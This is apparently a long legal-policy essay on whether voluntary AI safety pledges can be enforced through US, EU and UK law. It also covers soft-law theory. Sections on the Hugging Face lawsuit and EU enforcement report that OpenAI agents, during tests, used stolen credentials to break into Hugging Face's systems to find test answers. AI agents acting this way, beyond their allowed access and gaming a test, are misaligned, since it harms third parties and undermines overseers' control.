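An advocacy group may be able to sue where a customer can't. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can lose "money or property" by diverting staff time to respond to an unfair practice that threatens its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. An AI safety group might therefore be able to sue if it spent weeks helping the public deal with a developer's false safety claims. It is less clear whether the group would also have to show that the claims had deceived it.

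Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, under California's Unfair Competition Law on 12 November 2026. All five had signed up to the White House Accord six weeks earlier, directly or through a subsidiary. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the danger of the companies' models and their executives' own warnings about it, rather than with broken promises. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want the court to halt further development. A judge might find it easier to order a company to stop making a false claim about testing, but that would do little for plaintiffs who think the technology can't be controlled.

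### Investors and securities fraud

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove six things:

1. The company made a false statement, or left out a fact that made its statement misleading.
2. The statement was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.
3. The company knew that it was misleading, or was extremely reckless about whether it was.
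4. The deception was connected with buying or selling a security.
5. The investor relied on the statement.
6. The deception caused a financial loss, typically because the share price fell when the truth came out.

Investors can establish reliance more easily than customers can. If a company's shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects its public statements, so a Google shareholder could sue without having read the Seoul commitments. An early investor in a private company wouldn't have that presumption.

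Most investors who sue over codes of conduct lose because the courts consider the codes too vague. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued after the company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of an ethics code he had promoted after an earlier scandal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it describes how employees should behave without implying that all of them do. The judges also worried that if a code did imply this, a company would commit fraud whenever somebody broke it.

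The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules, and its code of ethics stressed acting with integrity. Its share price fell after regulators found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The judges thought no reasonable investor would have relied on such generic statements as assurance that Cigna was complying.

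#### When a statement is specific enough

The same court had sided with investors five years earlier in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar-panel maker, described its pollution-control equipment in the prospectus for its American share sale and said that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. According to the investors, the company already knew that the equipment wasn't preventing serious pollution. Local residents protested, the plant temporarily closed, and the share price fell. The court let the case go ahead because the description would have reassured investors that the company's precautions were reasonably effective.

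An AI company's statement that "we take safety seriously" resembles Cigna's code, but a statement that outside experts tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge, or that staff monitor its agents around the clock, is much closer to what Jinkosolar told investors. If the company knew these precautions were failing and didn't disclose it, the statement could mislead investors even if the experts and monitors existed.

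Investors would find it harder to sue over a pledge about future tests. Federal law protects a listed company's forward-looking statements if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statements were false. That would cover many promises about next year's models. Investors would also have to show that the broken promise caused their loss, and Google's share price is unlikely to fall because a model card was 22 days late. They would have a better chance if a model caused an accident and the news revealed that the company had never run the tests it claimed to have run.

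#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which brings in a stricter law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable for a materially false statement in its registration document, which includes the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Buyers don't normally have to prove that they read it, and the protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic would therefore face a much greater legal risk for falsely stating in the prospectus that it had kept a White House commitment than for making the same claim only in a blog post.

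Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

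Anthropic seems to have been cautious about making promises in its S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company will accept evaluators working inside it but won't carry out the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" unless the industry does so too. An investor who bought shares after reading the filing could hardly claim to have expected Anthropic to slow down alone. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, investors who care about safety have few firm commitments in the prospectus to sue over.

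Long warnings don't always protect a company. Facebook told investors in 2017 that somebody might misuse its users' data, although Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic disclosed before it filed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so describing such break-ins to investors as purely hypothetical would be risky.

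Statements outside the prospectus could also matter once the shares are trading. Anthropic's website has a summary, last updated in July 2026, of how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That wording doesn't mean the company has met all of them, so an investor would need to find a specific entry that was false.

Warnings to investors can also help other plaintiffs. Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November to say that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Two days later, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quoted the passage against it. An injured person could do the same, because the warning makes it hard for Anthropic to argue it couldn't have foreseen a disaster.

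### Injured people and negligence

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. A pledge could help mainly with the second point, as evidence of what careful developers do.

New York's highest court considered such evidence in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). A tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door broke. His landlord had used ordinary glass, although experts testified that landlords had been switching to shatterproof glass for years. The court held that this custom was enough to support a verdict of negligence, but that the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable and whether the landlord had been careless in ignoring it.

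A pledge may not establish a custom, because custom depends on what an industry does rather than what it said it would do. A developer could argue that outside testing was never customary, citing the low average score for testing that Wang and colleagues found.

The plaintiff's best reply comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Without working radios, the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still found these owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On this reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse itself by showing that its rivals skipped the same tests. The pledge would hurt its defence, since it had publicly agreed that testing was worth doing and presumably thought it was possible.

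According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI has made a related argument, that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the fact that other labs face the same problem would be relevant to a negligence claim but wouldn't settle it.

The same principle can protect a developer that breaks a promise. A promise may go beyond what reasonable care requires, so a company that breaks it may still have been reasonably careful. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's highest court wouldn't let an injured man use a streetcar company's own safety rules to establish how careful the company had to be, partly because that would reward companies with no rules. Many courts now let juries see such rules, but generally as one piece of evidence among others.

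Causation may be the hardest step. Even if outside testers would have found the flaw, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. The 2023 commitments wouldn't help her show this, so she would need other evidence, such as internal emails or what the company did after earlier tests.

#### Promises that others rely on

Another theory is that the pledge itself creates the duty. The best-known version is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. It applies when somebody agrees to provide a service to another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third party. If he provides it carelessly, he can be liable for physical harm to the third party if his carelessness increased the risk, if he had taken over a duty that the other person owed, or if somebody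 relied on him.

The Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had let a lighthouse's light go out, and a tug ran aground, damaging its cargo. The government didn't have to run a lighthouse, but the court held that once it did, and sailors had come to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it wasn't.

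An injured person could compare a promised safety test to that lighthouse, but few people rely on a White House pledge the way sailors rely on its light. Judges also define undertakings narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicones for Dow Corning, the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed the women no duty because its research was too limited and too distant from the implants they later received. A developer could similarly argue that a test for dangerous biological knowledge was not meant to protect someone harmed by a cyberattack.

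The wording of section 324A creates two more problems. A developer that tests its own model may not be providing a service to anyone else, so the section would fit an outside auditor better. The section also covers only physical harm to people or property. Stanciuc reported that California alleges OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees would struggle to use the section unless the intrusion had also led to physical harm.

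People who say that chatbots injured them can already sue without relying on a pledge. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is suing for negligence, product liability and unfair competition. In July 2026 a man sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on similar grounds over a mental health crisis. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, argues that OpenAI deliberately designed its product to encourage emotional dependence. The White House and Seoul commitments would add little to such cases because they focus mainly on other dangers.

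### The private lawsuit over Hugging Face

The private lawsuit closest to the subject of the pledges began on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House Accord. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) shows that LASST is suing in its own name, although Duball called the case a class action. LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers and against unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

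LASST's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". The statute mainly lets the owner of an affected computer sue. LASST doesn't own one, so it is using the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the attack, the kind of loss the court accepted in the *Aetna* case.

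OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". It will probably argue that it didn't knowingly break into anything. KQED reported that, by OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and got in partly by using stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company. LASST replies that OpenAI's staff either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it. It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the models' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

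A California law that took effect in January 2026 also limits OpenAI's defence. Under the law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to establish that OpenAI had the required knowledge, and OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed Hugging Face and not LASST.

That law is separate from SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI. Neither Lotz nor Bot Mutiny reports that LASST relies on SB 53 or on any voluntary commitment. A private plaintiff might try to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53 as well, but the legislature reserved the statute's civil penalties for the attorney general, and OpenAI would argue that this rules out private lawsuits. The LASST case is at an early stage, and no ruling on its merits has been reported.

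Hugging Face has the most obvious losses, and it owns the computers. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that neither demand was a lawsuit. Hugging Face could sue directly under the computer-crime statute, without having to show that it had relied on a pledge.

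## Are voluntary commitments easier to enforce in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Under EU consumer law, breaking a voluntary code may in itself count as misleading consumers, a point that lawyers in the United States still have to argue case by case. British law has a similar rule, and the British regulator can fine a company for a first offence without going to court. But both rules have conditions that most summit pledges would probably not meet. The EU has made more progress with another kind of voluntary document, a code of practice that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

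### The directive's rule on codes of conduct

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, bans businesses from misleading consumers. Every member state has written it into national law. Under Article 6(2)(b), a business that breaks a promise misleads consumers if:

1. the promise is in a code of conduct;
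2. the business has undertaken to be bound by that code;
3. the promise is firm and verifiable, and more than an aspiration;
4. the business indicates in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it; and
5. the breach is likely to change a decision that the average consumer makes about a product.

This rule avoids one of the main difficulties the FTC faces with promises about the future. The breach itself counts as misleading, so the company's intent when it made the promise wouldn't matter.

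The directive is narrower than Section 5 in other ways. It protects only consumers, so a bank that chose a model because of a promised safety report couldn't rely on the directive. It also doesn't require member states to make codes of conduct legally binding, as the EU's highest court held in *Bankia* (2018), a dispute over a Spanish mortgage.

### Would a Seoul commitment meet the conditions?

Suppose a Seoul signatory sells chatbot subscriptions in France but never published the safety framework it had promised by February 2025. The promise to publish is probably the best Seoul commitment to base a claim on, because it had a deadline and anyone can check whether the framework exists.

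The claimant would first have to show that the Seoul commitments are a code of conduct. The European Union defines one as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, which "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound" in particular practices or business sectors. The Seoul text seems to fit, because no law imposed it, it covers a recognisable sector, and the companies "undertake" to do what it describes. Codes usually have an owner, such as a trade association, that revises them and monitors members. A company could object that the Seoul commitments have no obvious owner, but the definition doesn't require one. A better objection is that each company sets its own risk thresholds, so parts of the text contain few rules to follow, though this wouldn't help a company that had published nothing.

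The company might also argue that it never undertook to be bound because the commitments were "voluntary", but this argument would exclude every code the directive covers, since all of them are voluntary. A promise to publish a document by a certain date easily meets the third condition because it is firm and verifiable. The promise not to deploy a model above a threshold would be less likely to meet it, because the company itself assesses whether the model exceeds the threshold.

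The fourth condition is difficult to meet because a government press release isn't the company's advertising. The claimant would need a product page, or perhaps a blog post promoting the chatbot, on which the company told consumers that it followed the commitments. A company that never mentions the Seoul commitments to its customers can therefore ignore them without breaching Article 6(2)(b).

Even if the company advertised the pledge, the claim would be weakest on the final condition. The law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and a judge can decide how such a consumer would behave without seeing a survey. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a supermarket promotion, the EU's highest court held that the relevant decisions include entering a shop as well as buying something, so opening a chatbot's sign-up page might count too. But it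 is hard to believe that many people would have stayed away because a policy document about biological weapons was missing. The claimant also couldn't rely on a presumption that safety claims matter to consumers, as the FTC can.

A claimant might do better to rely on Article 6(1) of the directive than on the rule on codes. Article 6(1) bans false information about a product, including about the results of "tests or checks" that a business has carried out on it. If a developer falsely told subscribers that outside experts had tested its model, the claimant wouldn't need to show that the promise came from a code, but would still have to show that the false statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

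Falsely claiming to have signed a code is even riskier for a business. It is the first item on the European Union's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that the claim affected a purchase. Because lists of Paris Call signatories conflict, Sakana AI would want to confirm that it is a signatory before advertising this to European consumers.

#### Who could bring a case?

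National consumer authorities enforce the directive and can seek fines for a first violation. When several authorities act together on a cross-border case, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. Approved consumer groups can also ask a court to stop a misleading practice without showing that any consumer lost money, whereas a private plaintiff in California generally has to show such a loss.

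No European authority is known to have applied the rule on codes to an AI pledge. The nearest comparison may be a French case against Samsung, which later signed the Seoul commitments. Two campaign groups alleged that conditions in Samsung's Asian factories contradicted the ethical commitments on its website. In 2019 a judge placed the company's French subsidiary under formal investigation for misleading commercial practices. The case ended in 2021 over whether the groups had the right to bring it, so it did not settle how a court would treat a broken corporate pledge.

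EU lawmakers have since become stricter about environmental promises. According to the European Commission, amendments to the directive on green claims began to apply on 27 September 2026. A business that advertises its future environmental performance now needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert has to check it regularly. The rule covers only environmental claims. If it also covered AI safety, a developer that advertised a promise to test its future models would probably have to publish a timetable and pay someone to monitor it.

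### The British position

In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations through which the United Kingdom had applied the directive. Parliament kept the rule on codes of conduct, with much the same conditions, and the ban on falsely claiming to have signed one. A claim over the missing safety framework would therefore have about the same strengths and weaknesses in the United Kingdom as in the European Union.

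The condition about telling consumers may be slightly easier to meet. The UK government's *Unfair commercial practices* guidance explains that commercial practices include anything traders do that could affect consumers and their decisions. A chief executive's post about a new chatbot's safety might well count, but the company would still have to state in the post that it is bound by the code.

The bigger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to have to persuade a court that a company had broken consumer law. Now it can decide this itself, order the company to compensate consumers and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can then appeal to a court. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 10% would be more than $35 billion, although a fine anywhere near that would be far out of proportion to a missing document. The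 FTC, by contrast, usually can't get any penalty for a first deception.

The CMA opened its first investigations under these powers in November 2025, into companies selling things like driving lessons, event tickets and furniture, mostly over hidden fees and pressure selling. The CMA had said it would start with the most serious breaches, including giving consumers objectively false information. A developer that falsely claimed to have run a safety test could fall into that group, but a dispute over whether a safety framework was detailed enough probably wouldn't. The CMA might also hesitate to fine companies over a pledge that ministers had praised them for signing, though it makes its enforcement decisions independently.

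### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

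These duties are quite general, so the EU arranged for independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the code as key to implementing the Act. The code appeared in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter draws on the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul.

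#### Signing and refusing

A company that follows the code has a recognised way to show that it meets its duties. According to the European Commission (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all providers under Article 53, and the safety chapter covers the extra duties on the most advanced models. But under the Act, only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

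A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them, which may take more legal work. The Commission warned in 2025 that companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny (Euronews, 2025). The White House and Seoul commitments have no such effect on developers that declined them, which did not have to prove anything to anyone.

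The European Commission has since used this approach with another code, on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026. It tells potential signatories that its enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, so they know in advance what officials will look at.

Lawyers are already reading the general-purpose code much as they would read legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the commitment's purpose, then gives companies a detailed checklist. Nobody has done a comparable analysis of the 2026 White House Accord.

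#### How promises affect fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, mishandled a request for information, failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation.

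Breaking the code isn't on that list. If a signatory drops a test it promised in the code but meets its legal duty in another way, the Commission can't fine it for the change. But when the Commission fines a company, it must take into account the commitments the company made in a code of practice. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The obvious reading is that a company should pay less if it made a serious effort to follow the code, and the Commission could argue that a company that signed the code and then ignored it deserves no reduction.

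Article 101 mentions a second kind of commitment, which is closer to an American consent order. If the Commission finds a serious risk, a company can offer to take measures, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers model evaluations and fines, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the company breaks the commitment.

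#### The July 2026 amendments

On 27 July 2026, the EU changed the AI Act's rules on codes of practice through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Article 56* originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act didn't define this phrase, and some companies may have worried that it would make the code harder to refuse. The amended article omits this power, but the Commission can still write common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate.

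The amendments did not weaken the duties on general-purpose models. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an overview of the changes, they rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now set a deadline for a developer to provide access to a model's weights and source code, or to anything else that the developer's own employees can use. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The UK's AI Safety Institute had no comparable powers when it was waiting for access to models in 2024. But the Commission may struggle to use its powers fully. Stan (2026),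 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that the office now expects them to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

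On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier addressed the models that had broken into outside systems during tests, telling reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. A regulator relying only on a pledge could not have compelled them to provide more.

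By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. No fine against a general-purpose model provider has been reported.

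The companies have a serious legal argument that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development" as well as their use. It may also matter whether a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, but KIberblick reported that the Commission wouldn't discuss which versions were available there.

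OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If a court decided that the Act didn't cover these tests, the Commission couldn't fine the companies for breaking the code's promises about them.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. These include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in March 2025.

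## Why might a pledge without sanctions still change conduct and later law?

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but no authority can fine one merely for breaking the Seoul commitments. Companies still keep many promises that nobody can enforce. International lawyers have long asked why governments do the same, since no police force enforces most agreements between countries, and many answer that a promise leads others to expect it will be kept. Economists who study pollution often argue that companies make voluntary promises when they fear a law.

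### Degrees of hardness

Lawyers often treat an agreement as either binding or not. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, instead rate agreements on three scales:

1. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds those who accept it.
2. Precision is how clearly it defines what they have to do.
3. Delegation is how much authority it gives to third parties, such as courts, to interpret it, apply it and settle disputes.

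An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. In the table, the first three ratings follow Abbott and colleagues, and the last two apply their scales to AI pledges.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests | High | High | Low |
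| Helsinki Final Act (1975), on security and human rights in Europe | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Seoul commitments | Low | Moderate | Low |
| 2026 White House Accord | Low | Low | Slight |

The Seoul commitments resemble the Helsinki Final Act. They don't legally bind anyone, but they are fairly precise in places, such as the deadline for publishing a safety framework. They delegate almost nothing, because each company judges its own risks. The White House Accord is vaguer about what companies must do, but it gives an outside auditor a role. The auditor can't order a company to do anything or decide what the accord means, so the accord seems to delegate only slight authority.

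Abbott and colleagues think one might reasonably regard a precise non-binding agreement as more law-like than a vague one with modest delegation. On that view, the Seoul commitments are slightly more law-like than the accord, even though executives signed only the accord.

Harder rules don't always change behaviour more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, but a limit of 55 won't. Similarly, a rule requiring two days of outside testing might not change the conduct of a developer that already spends two weeks on it, or might even lead it to cut that testing short.

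### Why choose a softer form?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped to devise the three scales, also wrote about why governments choose soft law over a treaty. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises their view that governments tend to prefer soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically sensitive, a treaty would be hard to ratify at home, or some parties would gain much more than others. Defenders of soft law also point out that it is fast and flexible and that organisations other than states can take part directly.

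Most of this fits the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies from several continents accepted them about six months after the first AI safety summit. A treaty would probably have taken years, companies couldn't have signed it, and the United States would normally have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join. Nobody knew which safety tests would still be useful by the time a treaty came into force. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law is sometimes a "way station to harder legalization", but they think it is often the better choice in its own right.

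*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) offers two further explanations that bear on AI. One is that countries may prefer a softer agreement because punishing a breach can hurt both sides, as when one retaliates with tariffs. They will break the softer agreement more often, but each breach will do less damage. This explains little about AI pledges, because a court can order a company to pay someone else, who gains what the company loses.

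Guzman and Meyer's other explanation, which they call the delegation theory, fits AI better. (They use "delegation" in a different sense from Abbott and colleagues.) When parties are unsure whether a rule will suit future conditions, a soft rule lets one of them depart from it and lead the others towards a better one. A developer might drop an outdated test and explain why, and its rivals might copy the change without a summit to renegotiate the text. But a developer can also drop a good test because it is expensive. Guzman and Meyer expect parties to choose soft law when they think useful departures will outweigh selfish ones.

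A theory about countries can explain only so much here. Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising for General Motors to make an unenforceable agreement with its major suppliers, since it could easily sign a contract. The White House and OpenAI are in much the same position, because they have courts and Congress could pass a law. So the weakness of international courts can't explain why the 2023 White House commitments were voluntary.

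### Expectations without enforcement

Guzman and Meyer define soft law partly as promises that "create expectations about future conduct". One of their examples is SALT II, an arms control treaty that President Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979 but the United States never ratified. Ronald Reagan nevertheless announced that his government would keep to its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides complied for several years. A developer could similarly keep running an expensive test as long as its competitors run theirs, provided it can see whether they do.

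In the Helsinki Final Act, the Soviet Union accepted promises on human rights to get Western countries to accept Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and elsewhere soon formed groups to report on whether their governments were keeping those promises. The authorities jailed many of them, and no court could help. But the dissidents and Western diplomats had a specific text to quote, and some scholars believe this helped to weaken the communist governments, which the signatories probably didn't intend. British parliamentarians faced no such personal risk, but they used the text of the Seoul commitments in much the same way when they accused Google of breaking them.

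Abbott and colleagues point out that non-binding declarations can also lead to binding agreements by changing what people regard as normal. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational when the United Nations adopted it in 1948, but governments later put many of its rights into a binding covenant. A non-binding commitment can also weaken objections to a later law. A company that promised in 2023 to have outside experts test its models would find it awkward to tell legislators that such testing is impossible, though it could still object to their version of the test.

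#### Did the promise cause the conduct?

Shaffer and Pollack borrow a distinction between compliance and effectiveness from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. A company complies with a promise if its conduct matches the words, but the promise is effective only if it caused that conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, months before the Seoul summit, so they complied with that part of the Seoul commitments almost automatically, and the commitments can't have caused those first frameworks.

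The evidence is better for some other signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, experts were already drafting the EU's code of practice, which would ask for something similar, so these companies might have written frameworks in 2025 anyway. The deadline probably had more effect on when they published than on whether they did.

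A promise can also work through a company's reputation, but Guzman and Meyer warn that this pressure is limited and unpredictable. It is particularly weak when outsiders can't see whether a promise has been broken. If they are right, pledges should influence what companies publish more than what they do in private, such as how they guard model weights.

### Getting somebody else to enforce it

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that soft law for AI, which lacks sanctions, needs accountability and indirect enforcement, meaning pressure from someone other than a government applying the document itself. Much of it has neither. Marchant (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, cites a survey by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of more than 600 AI soft-law programmes adopted by the end of 2019, only 31% of which publicly disclosed any provision for implementation or enforcement.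 Governments took part in developing these programmes more often than any other kind of organisation, so the gap isn't simply due to industries writing their own rules. The survey predates all the major government-brokered pledges, but they would not have improved the figure much.

Medical research shows how well indirect enforcement can work. Researchers had long agreed that they should register clinical trials in a public database before starting them, so that nobody could hide bad results, but many did not. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. Deborah Zarin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that registrations in the main American database rose by 73% between May and October of that year. The journals had no legal authority over researchers, but researchers badly wanted to publish in them.

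Insurers and large customers could indirectly enforce AI commitments. A bank might refuse to buy a model without an up-to-date safety report, and write that condition into its contract. The developer would then owe the bank a legal duty to do what it had voluntarily promised the White House. But the bank may not insist on the condition if it thinks one developer's product is far better than the rest. Marchant thinks indirect enforcement can make soft law more credible while keeping it flexible, though a contract that specified every test in detail would lose some of that flexibility.

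### The threat of a law

Pressure from customers may matter less than pressure from legislators. The best-known model of this comes from two economists, Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. They were interested in pollution, but the logic is general. A regulator and a company try to agree on voluntary measures. If they fail, the legislature may impose binding rules, though it may also do nothing. The company therefore compares a certain cost now with a possible cost later, and in simple form it accepts if:

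cost of voluntary measures ≤ probability of legislation × cost of complying with the law

Suppose that complying with mandatory safety rules would cost a developer 100 and that the rules are 20% likely to pass. The developer would accept voluntary measures that cost up to 20. If that likelihood falls to 5%, it would accept only measures that cost up to 5.

The severity of the law matters as much as its likelihood. If the law would cost the developer 2,000 by stopping it from training its next model, a 5% chance of the law passing would justify spending up to 100 to avoid it. A small chance of a drastic law could therefore affect companies more than a mild law that is almost certain to pass.

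#### What bargaining power changes

The formula gives the most the company would accept, while the government's minimum depends on what it expects to get by waiting. Suppose the law would produce 100 units of safety, and the government cares only about safety. A 20% chance of the law is worth 20 units, so the government should refuse any agreement that offers less. Suppose also that each unit costs the company 1 under the law but only 0.8 when it can choose its own methods. The company can then provide those 20 units at a cost of 16.

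Any agreement that costs the company between 16 and 20 leaves both sides at least as well off as waiting. A government with all the bargaining power can make the company spend 20 and provide 25 units of safety. A company with all the bargaining power will spend 16 and provide 20 units. If the threat falls to 5%, the range shrinks to between 4 and 5, and even a government with all the bargaining power can get only about 6 units, so the threat matters far more than bargaining power in this example.

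In an earlier version of their work, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The agreement generally achieves more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, though it may not.

#### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

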